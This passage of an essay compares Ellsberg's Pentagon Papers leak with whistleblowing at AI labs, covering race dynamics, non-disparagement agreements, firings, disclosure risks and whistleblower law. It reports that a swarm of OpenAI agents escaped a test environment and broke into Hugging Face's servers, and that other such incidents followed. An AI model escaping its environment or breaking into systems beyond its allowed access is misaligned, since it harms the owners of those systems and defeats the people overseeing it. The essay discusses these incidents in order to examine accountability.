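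Shapira draws a broader lesson from *The Doomsday Machine*, which convinced him that serious people will run a real risk of destroying civilisation and treat it as routine work. He expects them to do the same with AI. He recalls an Anthropic employee who was glad the company was at the forefront because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was going to "do something" when AI became superintelligent. The employee did not know what. One employee's ignorance is poor evidence that a company has no plan, but Hubinger's public statement that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" is much better. The nuclear history can show that institutions tolerate risks of this size, but not whether AI poses one.

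### The warning about mistaken races

In *Are you really in a race?*, written in 2022 for a forum popular with people who work on AI risk, Haydn Belfield is more interested in the younger Ellsberg, who believed in the missile gap. Belfield pairs him with the Manhattan Project scientists, who thought they were racing Hitler to the bomb. Germany had decided against a full atomic programme in June 1942, partly because its experts expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. By Belfield's estimate, these two mistaken beliefs brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade and long-range missiles by around five years. These are guesses about what would otherwise have happened, but both programmes did depend on scientists who argued for them and then built the weapons.

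Much of the essay describes working at RAND. Researchers came and went at all hours, so the building's lights stayed on all night. Ellsberg and a colleague, both in their late twenties, did not join the generous pension plan because they doubted they would live to collect. When a former Harvard adviser accused Ellsberg of selling out for a high salary, he replied that he would gladly work there for nothing. Early on, he gave an opinion in a meeting and was delighted when the strategist Herman Kahn told him, "You're absolutely wrong," because he felt he had found a home.

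Belfield had heard people in the AI risk community say the same things about pensions and working for free. The resemblance suggests that being clever, sincere and frank with one another will not protect them from a shared mistake, though it does not show that they are wrong about AI. Belfield feared that the people most worried about an AI race would one day support a "sprint" to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. They might do so because they believed a dangerous rival had more than a 10 per cent chance of getting there first. He meant a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which at its peak cost 0.4 per cent of US GDP in a year, equivalent to about $84 billion when he wrote.

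His first lesson is to check that the race is real. He suggests watching whether a rival's leading researchers stop publishing, where it is using large amounts of computing power, and what its government is spending.

A commenter named Christian thought this showed hindsight bias, because nobody in 1939 could rule out a Nazi bomb, and the consequences would have been so terrible that building one first was the right decision. Belfield largely agreed, and had already written that the scientists were arguably right given what they knew. But he replied that better information would still have been valuable, and that the American build-up continued even after the truth came out, in 1944 and again in 1961. This reply is stronger than the original argument because it criticizes continuing the race after the reason for it had gone, rather than starting it, which was defensible.

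Another commenter, Stefan, objected that Belfield had picked two cases that suited him. Belfield also mentions cases where a country underestimated its rival, such as the American estimate that the Soviet Union would need a decade to build a bomb, but he draws no lesson from them. He conceded that the essay could not establish how often countries imagine races. He had wanted to give machine learning researchers a memorable story, so that some of them might one day ask, "wait am I in an Ellsberg situation?" That is a reasonable aim, but the essay only gives researchers a reason to check whether a race is real, without indicating what they are likely to find.

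The second lesson is to be wary of secrecy, since it helped keep both myths alive. Joseph Rotblat resigned from the Manhattan Project after learning in 1944 that there was no German bomb programme to deter, and officials threatened him with deportation to stop him telling colleagues why. A commenter named Pablo pointed out that the other scientists at Los Alamos had access to the same information and stayed. Secrecy therefore explains only part of their behaviour. People who have put years into a project are also reluctant to conclude that it is no longer needed.

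Ellsberg's warning to Kissinger about the effects of secret clearances has also circulated on AI safety forums. In one discussion, someone posted it alongside a 1968 article on how officials who doubted the Vietnam War were politely heard and then ignored. A former OpenAI employee recognised this pattern at the company and admitted holding back criticism for fear of losing credibility. The employee thought the effect Ellsberg described might also appear there as secrecy increased.

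Belfield's third lesson is that scientists should not give up their power too easily. A commenter named Rohin found this puzzling, because the atomic scientists had used their power very effectively, but for the wrong goal. Belfield explained that experts should not join in calling for a race because they assume it is inevitable, and should be willing to leave if the reason for the race disappears. In 1949 leading physicists, including Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe, strongly opposed building the hydrogen bomb, lost the argument, and worked on it anyway. Ellsberg thought that the only person who had left that programme in protest was his own father, who designed factories and kept his reason secret.

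Belfield and Michael Ellsberg disagree about why resignations matter. Michael thinks the lab will replace anyone who leaves, so only their public statement matters. Belfield thinks a sprint would fail without the top experts, so threatening to leave gives them leverage even without a public statement. Both can be right, since a lab can replace one researcher far more easily than a large group acting together.

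AI researchers now appear to see this power. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) reports that elite researchers are leading a revolt at their own companies. Willison, a software developer and blogger, describes *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement to the US government signed by 1,324 employees of leading AI companies. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist also signed it, so the staff who signed were hardly defying their bosses.

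### The race in 2026

Belfield thought the most likely mistake would be an American sprint against a Chinese project that did not exist. That mistake is now hard to make because American and Chinese labs compete closely. American labs also compete with one another. Coxon says researchers see the hazards clearly but continue because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

The Soviet Union did have four missiles at the time of the supposed missile gap, but American analysts were wrong about how many it was building and why. It is similarly unclear how much China would invest in AI if it were not chasing the United States, and whether it would keep going if American labs slowed down.

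China's progress may depend partly on American models. Amodei has warned that authoritarian governments could build models more powerful than American ones, and Willison quotes him calling for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations". Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If Chinese labs rely on it heavily, each American advance also helps them, much as espionage on the Manhattan Project helped the Soviet Union. The United States would then lose less of its lead by slowing down than it would if the two countries advanced independently.

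The politics have also changed since Belfield wrote. Martindale (2026), in *AI leaders clash over safety fears*, reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic are calling for a general slowdown, while the Chinese authorities, the US president and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia dismiss their fears. This differs from the missile gap, when experts urged a reluctant president to speed up. The governments that could negotiate a slowdown in AI do not accept the reason for one.

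Even a real race does not by itself justify going faster. Another commenter on Belfield's essay argued that most of the danger comes from building a system nobody can control, and much less from what a hostile country would do with it. If so, the winner is in as much danger as the loser. Michael Ellsberg makes the same point about the labs, and compares their fear of being beaten to successive presidents' fear of being the one who lost Vietnam.

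## How far does his case fit an employee of an AI lab?

Ellsberg had documents proving that presidents had misled the public. The best-known insiders at AI labs have mostly offered opinions about danger or complained about how their employers treat critics. As far as press reports show, none of the people discussed below released secret evidence that a particular model was dangerous, which would be the closest equivalent to what Ellsberg did.

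### What the lab insiders disclosed

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to develop AI responsibly. OpenAI wanted him to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company even by citing public facts. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers, puts the equity he risked by refusing at $1.7 to $2 million, about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

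The agreement also barred signers from admitting that it existed. Outsiders learned of it only after Kokotajlo mentioned his refusal to sign in an online comment and the news site Vox investigated. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and said he had not known that the paperwork let the company take back equity. Vox then reported evidence that senior leaders, including Altman, had approved those terms. As in 1971, confidential paperwork undercut what the person in charge had said in public, though this time the paperwork concerned employment contracts. Kokotajlo gave away no technical secrets, and he still owed OpenAI the confidentiality he had promised when he joined.

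In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". *OpenAI #8*, a post by the blogger thezvi, reprints it in full. The signers asked labs to drop non-disparagement agreements, create anonymous ways to report risks, and tolerate open criticism. They also asked labs not to punish people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

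The letter contained no secret documents and almost no details. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found one specific complaint in the press coverage, that "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Confidentiality agreements may explain why the signers said so little, but outsiders cannot tell whether a signer has nothing damning to report or has promised not to report it. At least one signer, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, said he had nothing he wanted to warn about at his current or former employers.

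Jacob Coxon also gave a warning without documents when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. In posts on X, he said that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", as Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports. This was an informed opinion about how the two companies behave.

The facts are less clear in the case of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired around the start of October 2026. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. The company later said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

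The researchers dispute this. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to make sure AI systems can still be monitored, and the researchers' letter says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

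*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) adds that Wang said she had opened an executive's email by accident, because of an IT error, and reported it within minutes. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and is firmly on the researchers' side, but he is right that OpenAI had not published evidence for its accusation. In their letter, the researchers complained about their dismissal and about safety oversight. If their account is true, they were employees doing authorised work when OpenAI fired them, not whistleblowers.

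### When leaders admit the danger

President Johnson campaigned on restraint while his administration planned to bomb North Vietnam. Lab leaders, by contrast, already warn the public about their own technology, and ABC News reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI want regulation and independent testing before release. Amodei said of Coxon, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". In *I Agree With Jacob*, the software blogger paddo (2026) concludes that the disagreement was never about the facts.

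That is right about the general danger, and even some retreats from safety promises are public. The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) reports that Anthropic has removed a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks, and critics could attack that decision without a leak.

But a company can still hide what its own systems have done. According to Koch, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in only after Hugging Face had announced it. Reporters later described other incidents involving a German-language wiki, an Australian Medicare site and US government websites. Koch says OpenAI kept at least one of them quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. Altman said the company had "not been as fast as we would have liked".

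These incidents became public without a whistleblower because they affected other people's computers. A bad result in an internal safety test leaves no trace outside the lab, so only an employee or an external evaluator with access could reveal it.

Broken commitments can be just as hard to detect. Jacob Hilton, who signed the 2024 letter, pointed out that the public had no good way to tell whether OpenAI was following its own safety framework, or whether the teams applying it had enough time to finish their work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired that year, says the company broke a public promise to give 20 per cent of its computing power to research on controlling very advanced AI. An internal record of how much computing power the team received would settle that claim, which a resignation letter cannot do.

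Leaders' warnings may also draw attention away from other risks. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told ABC News that talk of extinction was displacing concern about harms that exist now, such as the use of AI in war. An insider's evidence about one of those harms might still contradict what the company says.

### Could publication do harm?

The Pentagon Papers covered events only up to 1968, three years before newspapers published them. A lab's secrets are usually current, and some could help people copy a dangerous system. The most sensitive are model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who has them can run the model. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* warns that a law protecting every disclosure would let companies steal weights by hiring a rival's staff. Such a law could also protect people who publish details of a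 dangerous capability that criminals or foreign governments could then reproduce.

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI made a similar objection to the 2024 letter. He thought employees needed some whistleblower protection, but he believed the signers were asking for permission to disclose confidential information whenever they judged it right, which he called "obviously crazy". He also feared that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings. He said lab leaders had long allowed employees to warn the public about AI as long as they kept the company's secrets.

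Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues had sought her out for launch decisions, knowing she might delay them, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience answers part of Achiam's worry about meetings, but objecting inside a company differs from publishing its secrets. The signers had asked for somewhat less freedom than Achiam suggested. They accepted that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and should first use an adequate internal or official process if one exists. thezvi supported most of the letter but thought the protection for public disclosure went too far. He thought someone facing a true emergency should break the rules and accept the consequences.

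Much of the conflict between disclosure and security disappears when the public needs to know only a result, not the method behind it. Knowing that a model failed a biological weapons test would help an attacker far less than having the instructions it produced. Ellsberg made a similar distinction when he withheld the volumes on peace negotiations from the press. The distinction is harder to apply in AI because attackers can learn where to look from even a brief description of a weakness, and one employee may not know enough to judge what a rival could learn from it.

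### Who could act on the information?

Congress had the power to cut off money for the war, and eventually did. What an AI insider can achieve depends on whether someone is able and willing to fix the problem. Kokotajlo's case went unusually well because OpenAI could fix the problem alone and without giving up much. The day after the Vox article, Altman promised not to cancel anyone's vested equity, and Kokotajlo kept his. OpenAI later dropped non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit agreements and released most former employees from theirs, and Anthropic removed similar terms from its contracts.

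In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's nondisclosure agreements broke federal whistleblower rules. Five senators wrote to Altman, but AIWI found no public record of the commission acting on the complaint.

Coxon asked for much more, because no single company can stop a race. Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to pause AI development, but Congress has not passed one, and President Trump has dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a hoax. A finding about one model is easier to act on. The company's board can delay the release, and a federal centre already tests some models that labs submit voluntarily.

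### Channels short of the press

Ellsberg approached senators before he went to a newspaper. A lab employee can go to managers, an internal hotline, the board or a government agency. OpenAI has had an anonymous hotline since 2024 and has published a policy forbidding retaliation. But AIWI warns that those promises may not be legally binding and that the process may not be independent of the company's executives.

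Going to the board can also be risky. Aschenbrenner says that after a serious security incident, he gave OpenAI's board a memo he had written about protecting the company's secrets from foreign spies, and received a formal warning for doing so. OpenAI later fired him for leaking. He says the supposed leak was a document he had shared with outside researchers after removing confidential details. He also says the company told him it fired him, rather than warning him again, because of the memo. This is only his side of the story, but if it is accurate, OpenAI punished an employee for taking a security concern to the board that oversees it.

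Outside evaluators who work inside a lab offer another route, because they can see test results and question staff without relying on a leak or publishing model secrets. METR published a detailed report on the Hugging Face incident in late August, according to ABC News. Koch recounts that in September Altman called "employee-like access" for independent evaluators "a great idea". About two weeks later OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord that commits companies to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the accord's commitments "morally binding", but Koch objects that a lab in a voluntary system can still share only what it wants.

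Evaluators should be able to reveal some facts that would otherwise come out only if an employee risked a career. But they work at the lab's invitation, and RAND had a similar weakness because it relied on the Air Force for most of its money. Koch notes that Korbak had been a point of contact for one of the evaluators investigating the Hugging Face incident. Even if OpenAI had a good reason to fire him, his colleagues may now hesitate to speak freely to evaluators unless OpenAI makes clear what employees may share.

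### What the law protects

Ellsberg faced up to 115 years in prison. The people in these AI cases mainly risked losing their jobs and equity and being sued, and none is known to have been prosecuted. But someone who wrongfully discloses a trade secret can face criminal charges as well as a civil suit.

Nondisparagement agreements drew most of the attention in 2024, but nondisclosure agreements may keep more people quiet. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee who worked at METR, pointed out that confidentiality rules already forbid criticism based on what someone saw inside a lab. The only further criticism a nondisparagement agreement forbids is criticism based on public facts. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce a nondisclosure agreement against a genuine whistleblower, but an employee cannot count on that.

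California's rules matter most because most leading American labs have their headquarters there. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code protects workers who report a suspected violation of any law or regulation to the government or inside the company. It does not cover a danger that breaks no law. Federal trade secret law has the same gap. It grants immunity for confidential disclosures to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they are made solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

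Governor Newsom signed SB 53, a California law on advanced AI, in September 2025. It protects some warnings about dangers that break no law, but only if the danger could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also narrowed which employees qualify.

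The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover much more. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 to protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if no one has broken a law. Federal employees already have similar protection. The bill would also stop companies from using contracts to take these rights away. But Bullock and Arnold (2025) note in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the bill probably would not protect people who report highly speculative fears, and that it covers reports to the government or within the company but not disclosures to the media. It would therefore not protect someone who gave documents to newspapers, as Ellsberg did in 1971.

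The bill was still pending in August 2026. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical protections, which also covered contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) shows that businesses were still lobbying the armed services committees over the defence bill in October. By early December, there was no report that the whistleblower protections had become law.

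Sayidali and colleagues use the Hugging Face break-in to show why legal protection for whistleblowers matters. If an employee had foreseen the danger and warned the government, it is unclear whether current law would have protected them from retaliation.

### A hypothetical example

Suppose an employee of an AI lab has a memo in which a team there estimates a 20 per cent chance of a serious failure in a new model during its first year. The company tells the public the chance is 2 per cent.

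She should first check that the two figures measure the same thing. If the 20 per cent describes the model without safeguards, and the company expects safeguards to prevent nine failures out of ten, the remaining risk is 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02, or 2 per cent. Both figures could then be honest estimates, although she might still doubt that the safeguards work that well. The public figure might also come from a later test, or from a group that had good reasons to reject the team's estimate.

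The case would be much closer to the Pentagon Papers if both figures described the model as released and executives had accepted the 20 per cent estimate before announcing 2 per cent. The memo would then show that the company told the public something its leaders did not believe. The figure would be of little help to anyone trying to copy or misuse the model. The board or an embedded evaluator could ask to see the evidence, and the board could delay the release.

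Her legal position would depend on details that have little to do with how badly the company misled people. If the company broke a law against misleading investors or consumers by publishing the figure, section 1102.5 would protect her for reporting it to the government. If it broke no law, she might have to rely on SB 53, which would not help with a failure likely to cause $300 million in damage and injure nobody. Grassley's bill might cover her if Congress passed it, but not if she gave the memo to a newspaper. Ellsberg's rule on nondisclosure agreements, which makes an exception for secrets that conceal reckless danger, might justify breaking her promise, but it would not protect her in court.

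A colleague also thinks the chance of failure is 20 per cent. In his case, the company has published all the relevant test results and explained how it reached 2 per cent, and he thinks management has misread the results. If he is right, the danger is just as great. But he has no hidden fact to disclose, and other experts can check his reasoning against the published results.

His position is like Coxon's, and Michael Ellsberg's argument that worried employees should quit and say why applies directly to him. He can make his case from public information, so a nondisclosure agreement should not silence him, though a non-disparagement agreement could. Releasing confidential files would add little to his case, because they would show only that his managers drew a different conclusion from the same evidence.
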